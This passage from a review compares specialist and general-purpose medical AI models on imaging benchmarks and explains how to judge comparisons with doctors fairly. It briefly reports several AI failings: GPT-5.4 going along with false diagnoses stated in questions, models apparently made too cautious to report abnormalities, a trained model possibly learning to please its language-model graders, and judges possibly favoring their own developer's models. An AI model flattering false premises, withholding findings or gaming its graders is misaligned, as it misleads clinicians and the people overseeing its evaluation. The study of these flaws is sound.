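The results for written reports are less certain, because another language model judged them. It rated Neuro-VL's report better than GPT-5.4's 2.4 times as often as the reverse. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the judge's agreement with three clinical experts was 0.55, not far below the experts' agreement with one another, 0.64. But the researchers measured agreement on reports by GPT-5 and an older model, not on Neuro-VL's. The judge compares each report with one by a Michigan radiologist, so it could favor a model that has learned to write like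 those radiologists.

The 15.9-point lead is also over another model, so it doesn't show how close Neuro-VL comes to a radiologist. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which was available by October 2026.

Still, the result is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 had not learned all the relevant skills in training, because a much smaller language model did better when it was given a suitable encoder and trained on a hospital's archive.

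### Questions that assume the wrong thing

A doctor who orders a scan usually suspects something and may be wrong, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether a false assumption would mislead the models. The test included 320 normal imaging studies and 246 that showed either a glioma, which is a brain tumor, or an infarct, which is tissue that has died from lack of blood. A model succeeded on a normal study if it reported no disease, and on the others if it gave the right type of disease.

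| Study and question | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, neutral question | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal, question assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal, question assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Tumor or infarct, question names the right one | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Tumor or infarct, question names the wrong one | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4's 99.6% is little evidence of how well it reads scans, because a model that repeated the diagnosis in the question would score 100%. That model would score zero when the question named the wrong disease. GPT-5.4 scored above zero on those questions but failed more than half of them.

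Neuro-VL's resistance to false assumptions probably comes more from targeted training than from the size of the archive. During development, it had also tended to agree with such assumptions, so the researchers paired questions about one patient with another patient's report and trained the model to correct the mistake. The test closely resembles this training. Other developers could presumably train a general-purpose model the same way, without a million brain scans.

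Neuro-VL's lead over GPT-5.4 was smaller when the misleading information was in the patient's background instead of the question. When symptoms, earlier findings or a stated suspicion pointed to the wrong disease, Neuro-VL succeeded in 87% to 96% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 70% to 86%.

### Broad medical models on CT and MRI

Broad medical models should also benefit from specialist data, but their results are mixed. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, mostly from 2025, on 9,000 questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images. The questions asked which part of the body an image showed, whether anything was abnormal, and which disease was present. The models they also tested without the images scored close to chance, so the wording of the questions offered few clues to the answers.

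The next table shows seven of the 12 models. The middle column is balanced accuracy, so a model that always answered yes would score 50%. The last column is the average across all nine question types.

| | Kind | Names the disease unaided | Yes or no: is this disease present? | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Broad medical | 30.6% | 65.8% | 62.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | Broad medical | 13.6% | 67.4% | 62.1% |
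| Lingshu-7B | Broad medical | 15.7% | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | Broad medical | 10.2% | 54.2% | 46.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | General-purpose | 11.7% | 60.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | General-purpose | 15.8% | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General-purpose | 21.1% | 40.2% | 52.9% |

Butsanets and colleagues conclude that scale and broad training are a better foundation than current medical specialization, but they overstate how well their figures support this. They report averages of 51.5% for MedGemma and 48.9% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, but the nine scores listed for each model average about 62%. With the averages corrected, the best general-purpose model leads MedGemma by about one point and has more than three times as many parameters.

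The medical models also did better on the questions closest to a specialist's work. Four of the five scored higher than every general-purpose model at deciding whether a named disease was present. MedGemma was the best at naming a disease unaided, though it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have low averages partly because they scored only 27.5% and 17.8% on detecting abnormalities. Since 72% of the images were abnormal, a model that called every image normal would have scored 28%. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training made these models less likely to report abnormalities. If so, their averages understate how well they can interpret the images.

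### When the head start disappears

Lingshu-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra medical training, so comparing the two shows what that training adds. Lingshu initially scored four points higher. Butsanets and colleagues then trained both models on a large set of radiology questions, including questions about 750,000 labeled CT and MRI images. Both improved by around 20 points and ended with nearly the same score.

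The vision encoder showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained another general-purpose model twice, once with an ordinary encoder as the starting point and once with the medical encoder that Google developed for MedGemma. The version that started with the ordinary encoder did slightly better. The encoder's extra medical training had helped only until the models could learn from images like those in the test.

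After this training, all the models were still weakest at identifying the disease. Some of the 20 points may come from learning the question templates, which were the same in training and testing.

MedGemma's benefit over its base model, Gemma 3, also varies by task. MedGemma did worse than Gemma 3 on the Spanish exam for specialist training. When Zhong and colleagues lightly trained Gemma 3 on a set of image questions, its scores largely overlapped with those of MedGemma without further training. A hospital choosing between them would have to test both on its own task.

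### Medical models at the tumor board

Medical training can fail to help even when images are a minor part of the problem. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects 611 cases from YouTube recordings of tumor boards, meetings where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and others decide how to treat a patient with cancer. Models received a summary of each case and the slides from the meeting, then had to answer the questions that the specialists had faced.

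Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the specialists' answers. The general-purpose DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest of the nine open-weight models, at 3.43. Three of the four medical models took the bottom three places. The fourth, Meditron3-70B, only matched Ministral 3 14B, a general-purpose model with a fifth as many parameters.

This suggests that larger models do better, but the models also differ in age and design, so size may not explain the difference. On the harder task of simulating the whole meeting and reaching its conclusion, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest of 14 models, with 2.78.

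Li and colleagues also trained a small general-purpose model on 366 real cases, which raised its score on the harder task from 1.58 to 1.67. Reinforcement learning that rewarded conclusions closer to the board's then raised the score to 1.86. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, which is nine times as large as the small model, still scored higher.

RetinaVLM improved far more from a similar number of expert examples. Its staging task had six possible answers for one disease, whereas a tumor board can recommend almost any combination of tests, operations, drugs and trials. A few hundred cases can cover the staging task much better than the range of tumor board recommendations.

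Even the small gain is uncertain. Language models helped set both the training rewards and the final scores, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce output that language models score highly. Li and colleagues have not yet checked the language-model scores against clinicians' scores.

### "Lightly" trained general-purpose models

The strongest case for starting with a general-purpose model comes from the 18-model comparison by Zhong and colleagues. They paired medical models with general-purpose models from the same families, mostly from 2025 or earlier.

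When both kinds of model were used as supplied, the medical models led the general-purpose ones by about 7 points on questions about images and by 4 points at diagnosis, although the diagnosis difference could be chance. The researchers then trained only the general-purpose models on each task. After that training, the general-purpose models led by 9 points on questions and 18 points at diagnosis, and their average AUC on chest X-rays rose from 0.50 to 0.85.

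"Lightly" refers to how little of each model the researchers changed, not to how much data they used. For diagnosis, they trained only a final layer, and for question answering, they trained the connector and a small set of added weights. The chest X-ray collection has 223,414 training images, while one for glaucoma has 364. In every case, they trained the model on labeled examples of the task they later tested it on.

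The result is therefore better evidence for the value of task-specific data than for the value of scale. Because it compares a model trained for the task with one that wasn't, it also can't show that medical training is useless.

Zhong and colleagues compared the two kinds of model more fairly by training both in the same way. On image types absent from the medical models' earlier training, the general-purpose models led by 5 or 6 points, though the difference in diagnosis could again be due to chance. Training mainly on common medical images may make a model slightly worse at learning unfamiliar ones. A general-purpose model is a reasonable starting point for a hospital that has labeled scans and someone to run the training.

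### A million retinal images or a billion ordinary ones?

Comparisons between chatbots can't separate the effects of size, data and design, but comparisons between vision encoders can separate them better. *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics* (Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues, 2025) compared RETFound, which was trained on retinal images, with Meta's general-purpose encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3.

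They fine-tuned each encoder on ten tasks using retinal photographs. Six were about detecting eye diseases such as diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. The other four were about predicting heart attack, heart failure, stroke and Parkinson's disease. These are the average AUCs:

| Encoder | Training images | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 142 million ordinary | 0.731 |
| DINOv2, giant | 142 million ordinary | 0.800 |
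| RETFound, first method | 904,000 retinal | 0.809 |
| DINOv3, large | 1.69 billion ordinary | 0.816 |
| RETFound, built on DINOv2 | 142 million ordinary, then 904,000 retinal | 0.830 |

The best version of RETFound started as the large DINOv2, which scored 0.800, compared with 0.731 for a smaller version. Training the large model on fewer than a million retinal images raised its score to 0.830. Using twelve times as many ordinary images instead, along with better training methods, raised it to 0.816.

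Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. Retinal images helped the most relative to their number, but the general-purpose encoders came within two points despite being pretrained without any. With only a tenth of the fine-tuning data, DINOv3 was slightly ahead, at 0.728 to 0.720.

The advantage also depends on the task. When Zhou and colleagues tested the encoders on eye diseases in outside data, the AUCs were similar. For diseases affecting the rest of the body, RETFound had an AUC of 0.599 in data from another population and DINOv3 had 0.549, neither much better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

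An earlier comparison between the first RETFound and DINOv2 found a clearer split by task. DINOv2 was better at detecting eye disease, with AUCs of 0.850 to 0.952 for diabetic retinopathy against RETFound's 0.823 to 0.944. RETFound was better at predicting heart failure, heart attack and stroke. A general-purpose encoder may quickly learn the patterns of common eye diseases in photographs but may need more training on retinal images to detect faint traces of heart disease.

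Larger models didn't consistently do better either. The largest DINOv3 encoder in the study averaged 0.605, compared with 0.801 for the smallest. Zhou and colleagues didn't investigate why, and the largest encoder might have done better with different training settings. The team includes creators of RETFound, which gives them an interest in the outcome.

### Combining the two

The leading specialist models already depend on general-purpose ones. RETFound's best version started from DINOv2. Neuro-VL contains Qwen3, and its training examples were generated by GPT-5 models. The developers of general-purpose models could also license hospital archives, which would give them both scale and clinical data. Gemini's score on the first RadLE test nearly doubled over four months in 2025, which is the best sign that general-purpose models can improve quickly at reading scans. But outsiders can't tell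 how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new medical data.

Another option is to have a general-purpose model work with separate specialist models. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether heart patients would need hospital admission, for what reason, and how severe their cases would be. It had help from two small specialist models, one that interpreted reports of heart ultrasounds and one that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity.

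GPT-4o's average AUC rose from 0.671 on its own to 0.798 with both specialist models. Wang and colleagues present this as a comparison of input types, so part of the gain may come from the extra test results and not from the specialist models. A rival system of several language models given the same inputs averaged 0.755, which suggests a smaller benefit from the specialist models, about 0.04. The 613 cases were from one hospital, and the models were from 2024 or earlier.

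Passing findings from one model to another can also make the result worse. The benchmark for Neuro-VL included NeuroVFM, an earlier model that the same group had trained on hospital data. NeuroVFM writes descriptions of scans but doesn't answer questions, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer from its descriptions. GPT-5.4 scored about 7 points lower this way than when given the scans directly. A description can omit details that a later question asks about, and a model given only the description can't check the scan for them.

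## What makes a comparison with specialists fair?

A fair comparison gives the model and the specialists the same cases and the same information, and scores both against an answer that neither helped to set. It also needs enough cases and enough doctors for the result to apply beyond those tested. Most published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and the flaw can favor either side. The examples here mostly involve models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have replaced, but the same flaws would distort a test of today's models.

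### Where the right answer comes from

The reference standard can come from a biopsy, from following patients over time, or from expert opinion. A biopsy doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image, but requiring one excludes the easiest cases because nobody biopsies them, as happened in Lynch's skin-lesion test. *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which AI agents question simulated patients, took 120 cases from the diagnostic challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Pathology confirmed each diagnosis, but a journal picks such cases because they are unusual or instructive.

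Follow-up works if the disease will eventually become apparent. If Mrs. Webb's optician had sent her home, her sight a few months later would probably have revealed the mistake. But the researchers have to wait, and some patients never come back. A disease can also begin after the scan, and then a correct "no disease" result counts as a miss.

Many studies can only score answers against expert opinion. Suppose a panel gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90 of 100 scans. A perfect model would score 90% against the panel's answers, while a doctor who trained with the panel and made the same ten mistakes would score 100%. The AMD staging test had a related problem, because the junior ophthalmologists' own grades helped set the labels.

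A treatment question may have no single right answer. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 language models on 20 invented blood-cancer cases. A hematologist wrote the reference answers and other specialists reviewed them. The researchers concede that American and European doctors treat these diseases differently, so a model could lose points for a plan that another hospital would accept.

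### Who the specialists are

Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled 83 studies of generative AI from June 2018 to June 2024. Seventeen of them compared models with physicians, and the verdict depends on which physicians:

| Physicians | Their lead over the models, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
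| All | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

Some studies compare a model with the most popular answer from a group of people. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*, did this with 1,426 case questions from Medscape, a website for health professionals. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters. If three doctors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. A model could therefore be less accurate than the group's answer but more accurate than most of the people in the group.

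### Which cases get in

The mix of cases in a test can hide a complete failure. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that two of five models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" every time they had to say whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung. Half of the 864 X-rays did, so both models missed all 432 cases and scored 50%, which exposed the problem. If only 5% of the X-rays had shown a collapsed lung, the same models would have scored 95%.

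Leaving out disputed cases tends to favor the doctors. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* tested eight models on Japan's board examination for diagnostic radiologists. Several radiologists set the answers, and the researchers dropped any question on which the radiologists disagreed. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the remaining 233 questions, with 72%, while the radiologists would by definition have scored 100%.

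### A photograph against a full medical record

A pilot study of retinal photographs shows how much unequal information can matter. In *Diagnostic Agreement Between a General-Purpose AI Model and Retinal Specialists*, Vaz-Pereira, Vilaverde and colleagues (2026) used consecutive photographs from one specialist's patients, excluding only those of poor quality. Of the 66 eyes, from 35 people, seven were normal and the rest had conditions ranging from diabetic retinopathy to rare inherited diseases.

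Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model from 2025, received each photograph with one open question about the most likely diagnosis. A second senior specialist also saw only the photographs. The reference standard was the diagnosis of the treating doctor, who also had the patients' histories, other scans and test results.

| Match with the treating doctor | Specialist who saw only the photograph | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
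|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 36 | 11 |
| Partial agreement | 22 | 8 |
| Disagreement | 8 | 47 |

Partial agreement meant, for example, the right disease at the wrong stage, or the main disease without a second one that was also present.

Gemini fully matched the treating doctor on 17% of the eyes, which alone would suggest an 83-point gap. But a second, experienced specialist with the same photographs fully matched the treating doctor on only 55%. So 45 of the 83 points reflect what a photograph can't show, or ordinary disagreement between doctors. The remaining 38 points are the gap between the model and a specialist under equal conditions.

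That gap is still large, but the data come from one clinic and one specialist. The treating doctor also sorted the model's free-text answers into disease groups, so one person's judgment affected both the classification of the answers and the reference standard.

Researchers can also equalize the information by giving both sides more. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Dermatological Diagnosis*, Yamamura, Fujii and colleagues (2025) gave three models and 11 dermatologists the same patient histories, photographs, test results and microscope images. This comparison is fair, but it can't show how well the models read skin photographs, because they could often have worked out the diagnosis from the other information.

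The answer format also affects whether a comparison is fair. Readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* choose from a list when they try its diagnostic challenges, but the models in *AgentClinic* had to name the disease without one, so comparing the two scores would favor the readers.

### What an AC2 of −0.58 means

Vaz-Pereira and colleagues summarized their results with Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement between raters. It was 0.67 between the two doctors and −0.58 between Gemini and the treating doctor. As Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, explain, such measures subtract the agreement expected by chance:

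AC2 = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the chance agreement. Perfect agreement gives a value of 1, and zero or less means the ratings aren't reliable. In the pilot, full agreement counts as 1, partial agreement as 0.75 and disagreement as 0. Gemini's *A* is therefore (11 + 0.75 × 8)/66, or 0.258, and the second specialist's is 0.795.

To find *C*, take the share *s* of all ratings that fall in each category, then add up *s*(1 − *s*) over the three categories. The published results come out exactly if we treat the treating doctor as a second rater who chose "full agreement" for every eye. The shares for Gemini's comparison are then 58%, 6% and 36%, which makes *C* 0.529:

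(0.258 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529) = −0.58

The same steps give a *C* of 0.371 and an AC2 of 0.67 for the two doctors.

The chance figure of 0.529 is how often two raters would match if they picked at random among "full", "partial" and "no agreement". Someone guessing among a dozen eye conditions would match the treating doctor far less often, so a negative AC2 doesn't mean that Gemini did worse than guessing. The counts in the table are a better guide than the AC2.

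The AC2 of −0.38 between Gemini and the second specialist is even easier to misread, because it measures whether both came equally close to the treating doctor's diagnosis, not whether they named the same disease. Both were wrong on six eyes, and these count as perfect agreement even if one named diabetic damage and the other AMD.

AC2 values are also hard to compare between studies, because the partial credit for ratings one grade apart depends on the number of grades in the scale. In *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification*, this credit was 0.75 on a three-grade scale and 0.94 on a five-grade scale. Vaz-Pereira and colleagues call 0.67 "substantial", but that label comes from a scale for kappa that Geijer and colleagues consider inappropriate for the unweighted version of Gwet's measure.

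### How much 28 reports can show

In the AMD study, senior ophthalmologists rated reports on only 28 scans, and another 28 would have given somewhat different counts. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that fit the result. For a share *p* of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| | Correct reports | 95% Wilson interval |
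|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 of 28 (14%) | 6–31% |
| RetinaVLM-Specialist | 18 of 28 (64%) | 46–79% |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 25 of 28 (89%) | 73–96% |

This study is small, but it shows convincingly that RetinaVLM-Specialist's reports were better than GPT-4o's. However, the data are consistent with the specialist model being right anywhere from about 50% to almost 80% of the time. With ten times as many scans and the same share correct, that interval would narrow to between 59% and 70%.

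### Comparing two readers on the same cases

The intervals for RetinaVLM-Specialist and the junior ophthalmologists overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the juniors were better, because both reported on the same 28 scans. A paired test uses that fact. McNemar's test ignores every case that both readers got right or both got wrong. If one reader alone was right on *b* cases and the other alone on *c*, the statistic is:

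(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. The juniors had three reports that weren't rated correct and the model had ten. If the model also failed on the juniors' three scans, then *b* is 7 and *c* is 0, and the statistic is 7. If it succeeded on all three, *b* is 10 and *c* is 3, and the statistic is 3.77, just short of significance. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers need to publish results case by case, or at least the counts for *b* and *c*. (With numbers this small, an exact version of the test is safer.)

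Vaz-Pereira and colleagues did publish the counts needed for their study:

| | Gemini fully agreed | Gemini did not |
|---|---|---|
| Second specialist fully agreed | 8 | 28 |
| Second specialist did not | 3 | 27 |

The statistic is (28 − 3)²/31, or about 20, so the specialist's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 38-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 52 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because a patient's two eyes often have the same disease.

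### Other doctors, other patients

McNemar's test compares two particular readers, but a hospital wants to know how a model compares with doctors who weren't in the study. The 11 dermatologists tested by Yamamura and colleagues scored between 43% and 90% on the same 30 cases, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If a study recruited three such dermatologists, their average would typically differ from the wider group's by about 9 points (15/√3), so whether a model scored above or below them could depend on who took part.

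Multi-reader multi-case analysis takes this into account. Usually every doctor reads every case, and the analysis separates three sources of variation: some doctors are better, some cases are harder, and some doctors do unusually well or badly on particular cases. For *R* readers and *C* cases, the uncertainty in the doctors' average score is roughly:

Variance = *V*(readers)/*R* + *V*(cases)/*C* + *V*(both)/(*R* × *C*)

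Adding cases doesn't shrink the first term, so a study with three doctors and 10,000 scans still reveals little about doctors in general.

Studies often take the shortcut of pooling doctors' answers as if each were independent. *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* did this for questions about aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. An AI system got all eight diagnostic questions right, and emergency specialists, apparently three of them, got 22 of 24 pooled answers right. The paper gives a p-value of 0.044 for the difference, but these counts can't support that. If the two wrong answers were distributed at random among all 32, both would be doctors' answers 56% of the time. Both errors may even have been on the same hard question.

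### When a study finds no significant difference

Yamamura and colleagues found no significant difference between their three models, which scored 70% to 80%, and the dermatologists, who averaged 65%. They conclude that the models performed comparably to specialists. But their test compared three model scores with 11 human ones. To reach significance, the model would have had to outscore the dermatologist in about 30 of the 33 possible pairings, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

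Takita and colleagues' results have the same weakness. They found no significant difference between the models and physicians overall, but the interval includes a physician lead of up to 22 points. Sparse data can also make a single model look good. GPT-4 was significantly worse than experts and GPT-4o was not, whereas 11 studies compared GPT-4 with physicians and only one compared GPT-4o. GPT-4o may well be the better model, but with so little data, even a sizable deficit could have gone undetected.

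To show that a model is good enough, researchers must choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest deficit they would accept, before the study. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for its deficit lies within that margin. With a margin of five points, the pooled models would fail against non-experts even though the best estimate of their deficit is 0.6 points, because the confidence interval extends to 15.7 points. This result would leave open whether the models are worse.

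Showing that a model matches specialists within a set margin takes far more cases than most reader studies have. Suppose a model and a doctor are equally accurate, and on 30% of cases only one of them is right. It would take about 460 cases to narrow the confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy to five percentage points on either side of zero. Choosing the margin is a clinical judgment, since a five-point deficit in finding active wet AMD would harm patients more than the same deficit in recognizing late dry AMD. Vaz-Pereira and colleagues recommend that future studies set such margins in advance.

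### Prompts and missing answers

One problem that language models add to reader studies is that a score may depend on the wording of the prompt. Yamamura and colleagues told their models to answer as a top-class Japanese dermatologist, and another instruction might have given different results. The best check is to try several prompts. The two models that missed every collapsed lung did so with four different prompt formats, so the wording doesn't explain their failure.

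If researchers try many prompts on the test cases and report the best result, that result is partly due to luck, so they should choose the prompt on separate cases and publish it. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out that most studies in Takita and colleagues' analysis didn't report prompts in a standard way, so the analysis couldn't measure the effect of prompts.

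Models also name two diseases at once, stop halfway or refuse to answer. Dropping these cases usually raises the score, as dropping five did for GPT-5.2 in the gum-disease study. Researchers should decide how to count such answers before they see the results and apply the same rule to doctors who leave a case blank.

### Images the model has already seen

A model's training data may include the test cases. Yamamura and colleagues took their cases from a Japanese dermatology journal and acknowledge that both the models and the dermatologists might already have been exposed to similar ones. The Medscape questions and the *New England Journal of Medicine* challenges carry the same risk. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies they reviewed at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and unknown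 training data.

Braitsch and colleagues had new cases written to avoid testing models on cases they had seen in training. But they plan to release all 20 with the answers, and later models may then train on them. A private test set, like the one for Radiology's Last Exam, protects against this for longer, but outsiders can't inspect its images or find mistakes in its labels.

Releasing the evaluation code partly makes up for this. Braitsch and colleagues published the software that interprets the models' requests and scores their answers, so others can check the scoring rules for errors or run the same test on their own cases. A team with private images could also release its code, along with a few sample cases.

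### Models that grade other models

Researchers increasingly use another model to judge whether free-text answers are right. In Braitsch and colleagues' study, five copies of GPT-5 Mini voted on whether each diagnosis or treatment was correct, partly correct or incorrect. A hematologist scored 1,007 of the same items. The models' verdict was stricter than the hematologist's on 10.7% of these, more lenient on 7.1%, and the same on about 82%.

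The agreement is good, but the hematologist also wrote the cases, and a second expert might have scored them differently. Voting among the five copies corrects random errors but not a bias they all share. GPT-5 Mini was also one of the 32 models tested, so it graded its own answers.

A separate judge, Claude Opus 4.6, rated the quality of the models' reasoning and ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first. That ranking may be accurate, but a judge from another developer would make it more convincing, since a judge may overrate models from its own developer. This bias matters most when models have similar scores, as they often do at the top of a ranking.

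### Versions that disappear

Vaz-Pereira and colleagues queried Gemini through its public website on October 12, 2025, and published their results in April 2026. They could not control which version answered or how much its answers varied. If Google has since changed the model, nobody can repeat the test exactly, and the same photographs may now get different diagnoses.

Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked what 246 radiology studies from late 2022 to the end of 2024 had disclosed:

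| Detail | Studies that gave it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Date of use | 35.8% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Number of attempts per question | 22.8% |

Only 47 of the studies compared a model with human readers, and 20 of those mentioned whether the readers were blinded. Of the 82 studies that compared three or more readers, counting models as readers, just 11 used a statistical method suited to multiple comparisons.

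### What reporting guidelines require

Two guidelines cover most of these points. TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) set out in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. A study that compares an existing model with specialists should report:

- the model's name, version and last training date, and for closed models the date on which the researchers used it
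- the dates of the oldest and newest material in the training and test data
- how the researchers designed and chose the prompts, and the settings they used
- who assessed the answers, their qualifications and instructions, and how well they agreed
- how many people labeled the data, and their experience
- how the researchers compared the model with humans or other models
- whether the data and code are available

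Gallifant and colleagues wrote the checklist for models that handle only text. They advise researchers studying vision-language models to follow it anyway and to describe how they processed the images.

STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, was published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025 (EQUATOR Network record of *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). STARD-AI adds 18 new or modified items to the general STARD checklist of 2015, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists the main additions, including where the images came from, who labeled them, how the researchers processed them, and whether they tested the model on outside data. STARD-AI doesn't cover prompts, so a study of a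 vision-language model that stages AMD would also need a guideline that does.

Neither can make a comparison fair. Gallifant and colleagues state that their checklist doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model and isn't a tool for judging quality. A study could report every item and still compare a model that saw one photograph with a doctor who had the whole record, though readers would be able to see that difference.

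Researchers also have to follow the guidelines. Suh and colleagues found that 52% of studies reported their full prompts before TRIPOD-LLM appeared online in July 2024, compared with 30% in the five months after. Many of the later studies were probably finished before the guideline was available, so this comparison is a poor test of whether it works.

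## Does a better test score lead to better care?

A more accurate model can help doctors make better decisions, but few studies of foundation models have tested whether patients end up healthier. The strongest trial in eye care showed better diagnoses and referrals, but it didn't follow patients long enough to measure their sight. Trials of narrower AI tools in breast screening have gone further toward measuring patients' health. In lung cancer, a large trial found that AI sped up radiologists' reports without speeding up diagnosis.

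### From stored images to patients' health

Researchers can test at four levels whether a model would help patients like Mrs. Webb:

| Evidence | What researchers compare | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored images | The model's answers with a reference standard | Whether the model can do the task |
| Assisted reader study | Clinicians' answers with and without the model | Whether clinicians use its good advice and reject its bad advice |
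| Prospective use | Care of new patients with and without the model | Whether the benefit survives poor images, interruptions and full clinics |
| Randomized trial with patient outcomes | Groups formed by chance, one of which gets the model | Whether the model caused the difference, and whether patients are better off |

A model can do well on stored images without changing care, because doctors may ignore it. Assisted reader studies, such as the one in which radiologists caught more disease with DAMO RADAR's help, can detect this. But the readers know that no patient depends on their answers, and they often see far more disease than in ordinary practice. Prospective use removes both problems. Even then, other changes could explain the result unless access to the model is randomized. For example, a hospital that installs an AI may also hire more staff.

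A trial that randomly assigns doctors may still measure only whether they name the right disease, and not whether their patients' health improves. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) points out that studies usually test the algorithm alone, without the radiologists who would use it.

### EyeFM's randomized trial

EyeFM is a single-specialty model that helps ophthalmologists diagnose patients and write reports. Its developers trained it on clinical text and 14.5 million eye images of five kinds, including retinal photographs and OCT scans. Wu, Qian and colleagues published its trial in *Nature Medicine* in August 2025. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers tested it in three phases.

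On stored images, EyeFM detected diabetic swelling at the center of the retina from ordinary photographs, with an AUC of 0.883. Doctors usually need an OCT scan to detect it. Next, 44 ophthalmologists from six countries read images with and without the model. With it, they had higher sensitivity, wrote better reports and saved time.

The randomized trial included 668 people at a center in China that screens people at high risk of retinal disease. Eight ophthalmologists worked with EyeFM and eight without it, and experts set the reference standard. The referral figures below come from Trinoskey's *Clinical trial shows "eye care copilot" can improve retinal disease diagnoses*, and the rest from Ashraf and colleagues.

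| | With EyeFM | Without EyeFM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral decision | 92% | 80% |
| Standardization score for reports | 37 | 33 |
| Patients who followed advice on self-care | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed advice to see a specialist | 33.7% | 20.2% |

Wrong diagnoses fell by about two-thirds, from 24.6% to 7.8%. (Trinoskey calls the second row a "referral rate", but Ashraf and colleagues describe an improvement in accuracy. Trinoskey also gives the number of doctors in the trial as 44, but that was the number in the earlier reader study.) Ophthalmologists also spent about a minute less on each report, according to AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*. That article summarizes a review that describes this trial as the strongest evidence for any eye foundation model.

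With only eight doctors in each group, the better ones could have ended up together by chance. The dermatologists whom Yamamura and colleagues tested had scores with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If ophthalmologists vary as much, the averages of two groups of eight would typically differ by 7.5 points (15 × √(2/8)) even if neither group had a model. The trial's difference of 16.8 points is more than twice that, so EyeFM probably did help, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

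The last row of the table shows that a correct referral often doesn't lead to treatment. More patients followed the advice when their doctor had used EyeFM, perhaps because the reports were clearer, but two-thirds of those told to see a specialist still didn't go.

Ashraf and colleagues also point out that the trial took place at one center and covered mainly middle-aged people with common retinal diseases. It didn't measure whether patients' disease progressed more slowly or whether they kept more of their sight.

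A trial of another eye-care assistant, EyeAgent, will run at several hospitals and clinics in Hong Kong and mainland China. According to a copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah, the trial aims to measure diagnosis, treatment decisions, reports, efficiency and user satisfaction. It does not aim to measure patients' sight, so even a successful result would not show whether EyeAgent helps patients see better.

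### When a good explanation misleads a doctor

Doctors gain from a model only if they can tell its good advice from its bad. Song and colleagues tested this in a *Radiology* study of chest imaging and found that experts were harder to mislead. According to AuntMinnie, ten readers judged 100 cases, including X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans, with help from a language model that gave a diagnosis and its reasons.

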